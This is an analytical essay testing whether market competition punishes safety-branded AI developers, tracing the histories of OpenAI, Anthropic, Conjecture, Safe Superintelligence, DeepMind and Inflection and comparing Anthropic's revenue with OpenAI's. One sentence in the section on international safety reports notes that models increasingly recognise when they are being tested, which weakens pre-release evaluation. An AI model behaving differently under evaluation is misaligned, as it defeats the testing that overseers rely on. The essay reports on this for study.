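# The commercial record of safety-branded AI developers as a test of selection arguments

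## What do selection arguments predict for careful AI developers?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They sell access to their models by subscription or by volume of use. New models are expensive to train, so the independent companies also rely on investors. Some developers present safety as a main reason to buy from them, fund them or work for them. These are safety-branded developers, whatever they do in practice. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI researchers started in 2021, has presented itself this way most persistently.

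To make its AI safer, a developer may spend weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, run filters that sometimes refuse harmless requests, or turn a customer away. Making an AI system safe can take extra time and money or reduce its performance, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The tax varies and can be negative. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that the human-feedback training behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lowered its scores on some standard language tests. Anthropic researchers found the same year that similar training hurt small models and slightly helped large ones. Competition gives a developer no reason to drop a safety practice that benefits it at least as much as it burdens it. The hard cases are costly care, meaning safety practices that lose a developer money, time, customers or product quality that a less careful rival would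 keep.

Selection arguments hold that competition removes firms that bear avoidable safety costs, or makes them drop those costs. If so, a conscientious founder can change little, and only rules that bind every developer will keep the industry careful. But if the arguments are wrong, or hold only under special conditions, a careful company might survive and even lead others to be more careful. The commercial record of safety-branded developers since 2023 is the closest thing to a test of these arguments, though a small one.

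### The argument in economics

Selection arguments are much older than AI companies. Economists had long assumed that managers maximise profit, although managers lack the information to do it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that they do not need this information, because firms that make money survive and firms that lose money disappear, however their managers reason. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only the cars on that road would still be moving. An observer who knew where the petrol stations were could have predicted this, even though no driver chose the road for its petrol.

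Another of Alchian's examples is more relevant to safety. If wages rise and no employer changes its methods, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average use of labour will fall. If safety testing takes the place of labour in this example, an industry's average care can fall without any developer becoming less careful. In addition to this selection between firms, Alchian allowed for change within them, since he expected managers to copy whatever the visibly successful companies had in common.

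Armen Alchian's test for a firm's survival was mild. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability", he wrote, and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. A developer with an excellent product can therefore survive despite some wasteful habits, and costly care may be one of them.

He also warned bluntly that luck can explain long survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair stopped when the winner of the first toss was no longer ahead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. Long survival is not evidence of skill unless one knows how many players started. Only a handful of developers have ever marketed themselves on safety, so this warning applies to them with some force.

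Milton Friedman made the claim stronger. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a journal's introduction to a special issue, quotes the central passage of his 1953 essay on method. Friedman wrote that business behaviour may come from habit or chance, but that a business prospers and gains the means to expand when its behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation. Otherwise it loses resources and can last only if someone supplies more from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. On this view, a developer that pays for safety its rivals skip, and gets nothing back, is making a mistake that the market will correct. But the exception for outside resources is a very large one for companies that raise billions in capital.

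### Why imperfect firms survive

Winter (1964) made the most searching early criticism of Friedman's version in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalled that his simple models of an evolving industry had shown Friedman's conclusion to be sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

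Selection requires heredity. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains that Winter distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them. Selection takes time, so the market can favour or eliminate a firm's rules only if they last. A developer that rewrites its safety policy with every new model gives selection little to act on. The economist Edith Penrose made a similar point in 1952, and added that firms try to change the conditions they compete under. AI developers do this when they lobby for or against safety laws, which determine whether rivals can avoid the cost of safety measures.

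Winter's other objection is that selection can stop before it has removed every inferior rule. Suppose each firm follows a fixed rule for setting prices and output. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even keep their size, so the process stops when every remaining firm breaks even. Tokumaru shows that some of the remaining firms can have inferior rules, because at the prevailing prices those rules happen to produce the same action as the best rule. Competition has tested only the actions that the rules actually produced. Similarly, if an AI developer promises to withhold any model that crosses some threshold of danger, the promise costs it almost nothing until such a model exists. The firm's financial health before then is very little evidence of whether it could keep the promise and survive competition.

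Winter's work also partly supports the selection argument. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, cite it, including his later book with Richard Nelson, for the claim that if prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, profit maximisers accumulate earnings fastest and come to dominate. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reads Winter as trying to identify the circumstances in which a market would select maximisers. That reading is probably right, and Winter's question is probably the right one to ask about safety too.

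A more startling result came from Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model a firm's earnings fluctuate at random around an average. Its capital at time t is

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t),

where y is the starting capital, X the accumulated earnings and W everything the owner has paid out. The firm fails when Y reaches zero. An owner who maximises profit, in the sense of the expected discounted value of payouts, leaves money in the firm only while it earns more there than outside. Returns to capital diminish, so there is a ceiling beyond which every further dollar goes out to the owners. The reserve never grows past that ceiling, and from any limited reserve a long enough run of losses means ruin. Given unlimited time, such a run is certain to come.

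An owner who pays out less than the firm earns on average may escape. For earnings with mean m and variance s a year, and a constant payout w below m, the standard formula for a process of this kind gives a probability of surviving forever of

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

A firm that starts with 4 in hand, earns 1 a year on average with a variance of 4, and pays out 0.5 a year has a 63% chance of never failing. If it pays out the full 1, the chance is zero. Eventually, almost all the surviving firms in a population of such firms are ones that did not maximise profit.

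Dutta and Radner explain why investors would fund a firm that does not maximise profit. If the best return the firm could offer is higher than the return investors can get elsewhere, its owner can satisfy them and still have something left to spend on other aims. Only marginal firms, which can barely attract money, have to maximise profit. In Dutta and Radner's account, the selection argument holds in full only if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

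Not all of this applies to safety. The survivors in the model avoid ruin by keeping cash instead of paying it out. Safety spending uses up cash, so it makes ruin more likely unless it prevents losses big enough to threaten the company. The theorem also concerns unlimited time, while the AI record covers only a few years. The idea of slack does carry over. A developer whose product is good enough to offer investors more than they demand can spend the difference on safety, and competition won't necessarily stop it.

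Two further results weaken the link between efficiency and survival. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that where firms have market power, one of them can sacrifice profit and still come out ahead if doing so hurts its profit-maximising rivals more. A ruinous price cut might have this effect, and frontier AI has few enough large sellers for the point to apply. Blume and Easley report that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices shift as the mix of firms changes, and the most profitable method may change with them. They add that if investors judge every firm correctly and markets are complete, a wasteful firm never gets funded, so selection is instant. If some investors judge wrongly, the firm's survival depends on how its backers fare.

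Selection is also noisy. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and in which a weaker strategy persists because it gained an early foothold. It also borrows from biology the idea of hitchhiking, where a disadvantageous trait spreads because it is attached to a useful one. Costly care could spread this way. If a developer has both the strictest safety tests and the best coding model, customers who want the model will also pay for the tests, and the company's growth will seem to show that both are advantages.

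### The AI versions

Writers on AI risk have mostly built their own versions of the argument. The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

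In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, which makes Δ/e the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), that limit is 0.2. With half the enmity, it is 0.4. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that better information about everyone's capabilities increases it.

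Care falls in this model because each team lowers its own, and no team goes bankrupt, so the model describes change within firms. It also has no customers and only one finish line, whereas a real developer sells continually to buyers who may like its safeguards, resent them or never notice them. The model therefore fits a final race towards a decisive technology better than a market in software subscriptions.

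Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a broader evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist, and differences in success that depend on those traits. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three conditions, and that competing companies and armed forces will favour systems that gain influence at human expense, because organisations that hold back lose ground to those that do not. In this version, mainly the AI systems evolve, and developers select among them. As a prediction about firms, the argument is open to Winter's objection about heredity, since a company can change its safety policy quickly.

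The international scientific assessments are more cautious. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the first *International AI Safety Report*, of January 2025, warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to put less time and money into managing risk. Delay is the most obvious source of this pressure, because a developer that holds a model back for a month of tests gives its rivals a month to win customers, some of whom will not return. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes evidence relevant to the strength of this pressure. It reports that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary, so a rival can usually do less. Reliable testing before release has also become harder because models more often recognise that they are being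 tested, which presumably makes good testing more expensive.

The same edition contains evidence that does not fit a simple race to the bottom. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, in which case some care protects sales.

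### The race to the top

Anthropic reverses the selection argument, claiming that competition can make developers more careful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has argued that one company must first find ways to be both safe and competitive despite the trade-offs. If it succeeds, he says, regulators, prospective employees and sometimes customers press its rivals to do the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The company has an interest in this theory, which justifies building the technology it warns about.

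*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), a critical essay on Anthropic, describes the company's founding thesis in two halves. The first is that powerful AI will arrive anyway, so careful developers have to stay at the frontier. The second is that their example there will lead others to be more careful. The first half already concedes part of the selection argument, because it assumes that a careful developer that falls behind stops mattering. The second half, Amodei's mechanism, works through cases where safety and competitiveness go together because somebody rewards the care. It gives no reason to expect rivals to adopt a safeguard that only loses money.

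Copying is also hard to interpret. In Alchian's account, managers imitate whatever successful firms share, without knowing which part produced the success. Rivals of a careful and successful developer might therefore copy its safety tests, its coding tools or its sales team. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that similar regulatory pressure, rather than imitation, could have produced all of them. He suggests watching whether safety practices spread through the industry faster than new capabilities do. On the evidence to May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

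### When selection bites

The economic theory and the AI versions together give a fairly short list of what must be true before competition works against careful developers:

1. The care is costly. It takes money, time, customers or quality that the firm would otherwise have.
2. Customers do not repay the cost, through higher prices or greater loyalty, and neither does anyone else.
3. Rivals can avoid it, because neither law nor custom forces the same expense on them.
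4. The firm has no spare profit or patient funding that can absorb what is left.

The first three conditions are simple accounting. If c is the yearly cost of care, b is what care brings back through sales, cheaper recruitment and avoided accidents, and r is the similar cost that rivals bear, then the careful firm's handicap is c − b − r. For example, a hypothetical developer that spends $800 million a year on care, recovers $300 million of it, and has rivals legally required to spend $200 million has a handicap of $300 million. If it has more than that to spare, it can continue, but it will have $300 million less than its rivals to spend on computing power or price cuts and may grow more slowly. If it has less, it must shrink, find a benefactor or cut some of its spending on care.

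The fourth condition protects the firm more than its safety practices, because managers with ample funds can still decide that a safeguard is not worth a lost contract or a late release. If a safety-branded developer drops its costly safety practices and then grows quickly, its commercial success is what the selection argument predicts. Fast growth with those practices intact would count against the argument, but it would not show whether customers rewarded the practices or merely tolerated them.

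| What to look at | Markets punish care by shrinking careful firms | Markets punish care by making firms drop it | Markets tolerate care | Markets reward care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of careful developers | Falls behind that of comparable rivals | Holds or grows once the care has gone | Moves for reasons unrelated to care | Rises, and most where care is greatest |
| Costly practices in surviving firms | Persist in the careful firms, which do less and less of the industry's business | Weaken, above all where they delay a release or lose a contract | Stay in place at a bearable cost | Stay in place or become stricter |
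| Customers | Leave for less careful rivals | Threaten to leave, and the firm gives way | Choose on price and capability | Pay more, or switch, for particular safeguards |
| Investors and staff | Withdraw or ask for better terms | Stay, and press for fewer restrictions | Accept the cost | Offer better terms because of the care |
| Rivals | Go on avoiding the cost | Go on avoiding the cost | Keep their own practices | Copy the costly practices without legal compulsion |

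## Which developers have marketed themselves on safety, and what became of them?

Testing these predictions requires a list of companies, and a list drawn up from memory would bias the test towards successes. People remember Anthropic because it succeeded, but they easily forget a small firm that promised safe AI and closed after four years, which is the kind of case selection arguments predict.

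A fair list would include each developer that presented safety as a leading public reason for its existence at its founding or launch, set out to build its own general-purpose AI, and depended at some point on customers or on investors who want a return. The third condition is necessary because an organisation that needs neither is not exposed to market pressure. For the first condition, only what the founders said at the time counts, because successful companies tend to revise their accounts of why they were founded.

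OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), Conjecture (2022) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) have clearly marketed themselves on safety. DeepMind and Inflection are borderline cases but worth following because both ended up largely inside bigger companies.

Several others fall outside the rule. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, mainly promised AI that people could understand and customise. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the same year, is dedicated to safety, but it is a nonprofit with no shareholders. Aligned AI, a small Oxford company co-founded by Stuart Armstrong, who also helped create the race model, develops alignment methods but does not build large models. Elon Musk's xAI is harder to classify. Its stated purpose in 2023 was to understand the universe, though Musk also argued that a sufficiently curious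 AI would want to keep humanity around. Including xAI would add a large company to the list, and researchers at rival developers have publicly criticised its safety practices.

### DeepMind and Inflection

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the public aim of solving intelligence. Legg had worried for years that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but the company did not market itself on safety, so strictly it does not count as a safety-branded developer. Safety became part of its public image in January 2014, when Google bought it for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders obtained an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use.

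The conditions proved weak. Google never named the board's members, and outsiders could not tell what, if anything, the board did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. By 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees were protesting against Google's contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its own public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

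The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models and is among the industry's leaders in late 2026. It has never had to support itself from sales, and Google's advertising profits give it more financial slack than any independent developer has, so its survival is weak evidence about what customers or investors will tolerate. DeepMind's founders could set conditions while they still owned a company Google wanted, but after the sale they could only make requests.

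Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection with Karén Simonyan, also from DeepMind, and the investor Reid Hoffman. They made it a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In May 2023 Inflection launched Pi, a chatbot it marketed as safe and as a kind, supportive companion. Pi's main purpose was still to be a good personal assistant, so Inflection only partly fits the rule.

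Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free, and the company relied on investors' money. In March 2024 Microsoft hired co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the staff, and paid Inflection a reported $650 million, largely to license its models. The remaining company switched to selling AI to businesses. A free chatbot could hardly have funded the next generation of models, with or without safeguards, and there is no sign that safeguards were Pi's main expense.

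### Conjecture

Of the safety-branded developers that failed, Conjecture is probably the easiest to forget. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the largest openly available language models of the time. In its April 2022 launch notice, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, the company said it aimed to scale up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its venture backers included Daniel Gross, Andrej Karpathy, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

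In *Our Story*, Conjecture's founders compare their approach to that of the Wright brothers, who built a glider that could fail without killing its pilot before they worried about a powerful engine. Conjecture saw language models as the engine and trained some of its own, but its main project was Cognitive Emulation, a design for building systems around these models that was meant to let people audit and control them. The founders also expected this to sell, because businesses wanted models that behave predictably.

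If enough businesses had paid for that predictability, safety would have been a source of revenue for Conjecture rather than a handicap. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing down. It had started with about $10 million of venture capital, too little to train models on the scale of rivals that spend billions, so lack of money explains the closure at least as well as too much caution does. But Leahy then joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His move from building carefully to asking for rules that bind every developer is consistent with having been convinced by the selection argument.

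### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. His partners were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had backed Conjecture. They named the company for its purpose (Hetzner, 2024) and described safe superintelligence as both its mission and its whole product plan. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's website as promising to develop capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company planned to make a single product, without the distraction of product cycles.

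The company therefore has investors but no customers. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts SSI's staff at roughly 50 and the money it has raised at about $8 billion. More than half of that came from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expected the investment to multiply its computing power by ten within a year. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) records that SSI had still released no model, product or paper by 14 November.

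Safe Superintelligence falls under Milton Friedman's exception for firms with outside funding. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, and another co-founder, Daniel Gross, left to work for Meta.

The protection may be weakening slightly. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that investors are pressing for progress towards a product. The report should be treated with some caution, because it gives no source for the pressure and the launch it expected within days never came. But FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has softened his position, saying in an interview that even a company aiming straight at superintelligence would release it gradually.

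Nobody outside the company can check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, because it has published nothing about either. Its record so far is evidence that some investors are patient, but it provides hardly any evidence about the commercial effects of costly safety measures.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, too, is a public benefit corporation. Its founders argued that safety researchers needed access to powerful models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. In March 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. It said it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available models narrowed.

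Critics say that Anthropic made stronger promises in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen reported a similar impression from a conversation in October 2022, that Anthropic would train the strongest models it could for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees have replied that this was roughly the company's priority at the time but never an explicit policy. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its rivals' models, and it has regularly advanced the frontier since.

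Keeping the best model off the market is a safety measure that clearly loses a developer sales, because customers who want the best will buy it elsewhere. If Moskovitz understood Amodei correctly, Anthropic broke a commitment once it became expensive to keep. If the employees are right, Anthropic gave up a habit that had been easy to maintain while it was still catching up. The two accounts imply very different things about Anthropic's honesty, but in both, the company had abandoned this restraint by the time it became a leader.

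Anthropic now sells model access and subscriptions, largely to businesses. It remains independent, although Amazon and Google own stakes in it. In November 2026, FutureSearch referred to trillion-dollar valuations at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and its backers pledged $1 billion. The founders wrote that human-level AI might do society enormous good or damage, and that a leading institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The nonprofit structure was already an answer to the selection argument that the need for profit makes developers careless, because a developer without that need could be careful.

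OpenAI's launch announcement is less explicit about safety than people tend to remember. Its plainest statement on the subject was that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. OpenAI's own copy of the announcement now omits "safely". The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward phrase, but it is a good reason to judge companies by what they published at the start.

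OpenAI made a much stronger promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made it because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions.

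In its charter, OpenAI promised to concede the race if a sufficiently careful rival came close to building AGI first. Few safety promises could require a company to give up more, but this one required nothing until such a rival came close, and OpenAI kept the power to judge which rivals were close enough and careful enough. OpenAI also committed in the charter to staying at the cutting edge, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Anthropic's founders later made much the same case for their own company.

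Within a year OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it said it would have to spend billions on computing and recruiting skilled people, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that let it raise that much while serving its mission. So it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high takes nothing from investors unless the company becomes enormous. OpenAI planned lower caps for later investors, who would reach them sooner.

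OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, defends the company's charter clause and profit cap as safety measures. The clause was meant to prevent a race in the final stage of AGI development, and the cap was meant to reduce the temptation to chase unlimited gains by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. By OpenAI's reasoning, removing them would make its incentives worse.

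The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was tested hardest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board still had its legal powers, but the episode had shown that using them could drive away most of the staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. That October it completed a milder recapitalisation, which removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general also insisted that the directors set aside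 shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

OpenAI also dropped safety from its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and finds that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The change is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it seems, because the remaining sentence closely follows the opening of the 2018 charter, written when OpenAI's safety promises were strongest.

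OpenAI's removal of its promise to step aside is more telling. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles omit the promise and give AGI less prominence. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. That is a coherent reason to stop promising help to a single winner. But by 2026 OpenAI had at least one rival that called itself safety-conscious and might plausibly reach AGI first, so a promise that had required no sacrifice for eight years was close to requiring a large one.

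### Does OpenAI support the selection argument?

The case for counting OpenAI in the argument's favour is that its history closely fits the prediction that competition makes firms abandon their precautions. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was taking on investors because it needed capital, and its investors later asked for further changes to its structure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, announced in 2025 that it would cut a planned funding round of up to $40 billion to $20 billion unless OpenAI completed its restructuring by the end of the year. Investors rarely state the cost of a restraint so openly. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and kept growing.

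OpenAI's growth under its old terms is evidence against the selection argument. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 with the profit cap, the nonprofit's control and the charter clause all in force, and Microsoft committed billions of dollars on those terms. The restraints evidently did not stop OpenAI from becoming the best-known AI company in the world. At most they became a burden later, when it wanted sums that no private company had raised before. It is hard to tell from outside how far OpenAI needed that money to survive and how far its leaders simply wanted a bigger company. Globes describes the 2023 conflict as an ideological one between Sutskever, who wanted a cautious nonprofit, and Altman, who wanted a profit-seeking company. On that account, OpenAI chose to change its terms, and competition only made that choice attractive.

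A defender of the selection argument can reply that competition also selects among leaders. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors backed Sam Altman, who favoured growth, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats. This reply is reasonable, but it stretches the argument. If any change of policy counts as selection whenever the winning side favoured growth, very little could count as evidence against the argument.

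The profit cap and the promise to step aside that OpenAI gave up were restraints on its incentives, whereas selection arguments are about safety practices such as tests, filters and delayed releases. A company could abandon both restraints while testing its models more thoroughly than before. The attorneys general also kept part of the old structure in place by law after the market had turned against it, which further complicates the case as a test of these arguments.

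On balance, OpenAI's history is poor evidence that competition removes safety-branded companies, but fairly good evidence that it weakens their founding promises. That judgement rests mainly on the SoftBank condition, without which managers' ambition could explain the history just as well.

### The six fates compared

| Developer | Safety promise at the start | Source of money | Position in late 2026 | What became of the promise |
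|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | AI for everyone's benefit, with no need for profit; from 2018, to step aside for a careful rival close to AGI | Donors at first, then investors, subscriptions and sales of model access | Independent and leading | Profit cap removed in 2025; promise to step aside absent from the principles of 2026 |
| Anthropic (2021) | Safety research on powerful models without speeding up dangerous technology | Investors, sales of model access, subscriptions | Independent and leading | Safety research continues; early restraint about the frontier gone since 2024 |
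| Conjecture (2022) | To solve the problem of controlling advanced AI | Venture capital, with a controllable product meant for businesses | Closing, as announced in March 2026 | Ended with the company |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A single product, with safety always ahead of capabilities | Investors only | Independent, without a product | Unchanged in substance, and impossible to check |
| DeepMind (borderline; promise dates from its sale in 2014) | An ethics board and no military use | Google | Leading, as part of Google | Board never made public; Google's pledge on weapons withdrawn in 2025 |
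| Inflection (borderline; 2022) | A kind and safe personal assistant | Investors; Pi was free | Founders and most staff absorbed by Microsoft in 2024; the rest turned to business customers | Lost most of the people who had made it |

Of the four companies that clearly meet the rule for counting as safety-branded, two lead the industry, one has no product and one is closing. The borderline cases include another leader, which Google owns, and a company that lost most of its staff to Microsoft. These records show that a developer can market itself on safety and still lead the industry, which rules out the crudest form of the selection argument for companies with a safety brand.

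The companies have fared better than their safety promises. The founding restraints at all three leading developers have lapsed or become much weaker. In Anthropic's case, the restraint was one that early supporters believed they had heard the company promise. Only Safe Superintelligence's promise remains in roughly its original form, and that company has never had a customer.

The sample is very small. If two more clear cases had closed and were left out, the survival rate among clear cases would fall from three in four to three in six. The companies are also not independent. Sutskever co-founded two of the six companies here and Suleyman another two, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Gross invested in Conjecture before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

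## How have Anthropic's revenue and market share compared with its rivals'?

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in all of 2023 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's was $10 billion. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that customers desert companies with a safety brand. But sales figures don't measure how many costly precautions a company took as it grew, or how many it could afford. What it could afford depends as much on its profits, fixed costs and reliance on a few customers as on its growth.

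### Two ways of counting Anthropic's sales

Until the autumn of 2026 nearly every published figure for Anthropic's sales was run-rate revenue, which multiplies the revenue of a recent short period up to a full year. It is a projection, not booked sales. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the company's formula:

run-rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees).

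If customers paid $5 billion for usage in 28 days and $500 million for subscriptions in a month, the annual run-rate would be $65 billion (13 × $5 billion) plus $6 billion (12 × $500 million), or $71 billion.

Anthropic first published its recognised revenue, the amount a company books for a period under accounting rules, on 26 October 2026. The figures were in its *S-1*, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The S-1 included accounts up to the end of June, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter accounts on 2 November.

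| Period | Recognised revenue | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | About $100 million at the end of the year |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $1 billion at the end of the year |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4 billion in July, $9 billion at the end of the year |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $14 billion in February |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May |
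| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $65 billion in July, about $71 billion at the end of September |
| October 2026 | Not yet published | $81 billion at the end of the month |

The annual revenue figures come from the S-1, as reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) covers the latest quarters. The run-rates come from several sources because Anthropic mostly announced them when it was raising money. *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the company's own statements for the start of 2025 and for May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* has the figures for July 2025 and January 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* has February's, and the investment site inter.capital has April's.

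The run-rate and revenue columns describe the same sales over different periods. A growing company's run-rate at the end of the year reflects only the most recent weeks, while its revenue for the year includes the weaker early months. If Anthropic's run-rate grew at a steady percentage rate within each half of 2025, from $1 billion to $4 billion in the first and from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second, revenue for the year would be about $4.2 billion. That is fairly close to the $4.6 billion that Anthropic booked. The two columns are also consistent for the third quarter of 2026, when four times the quarter's revenue was $67.8 billion, between the run-rates for July and September.

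Mistaking a revenue run-rate for a year's sales leads to large errors. Quartz (2026), which probably made this mistake, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $10 billion, more than twice the figure in the S-1.

One strong month also inflates the run-rate, and holidays can depress it. According to Ehsan, it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that the figure relies on internal data that no outsider has verified. Recognised revenue is better for comparing companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI follow different rules for recognising it.

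### Has Anthropic really overtaken OpenAI?

In December 2025, Dario Amodei told a reporter that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic first led on quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about half a year after his prediction.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | OpenAI's adjusted operating margin |
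|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion | – | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 19% | −150% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 15% | −109% |

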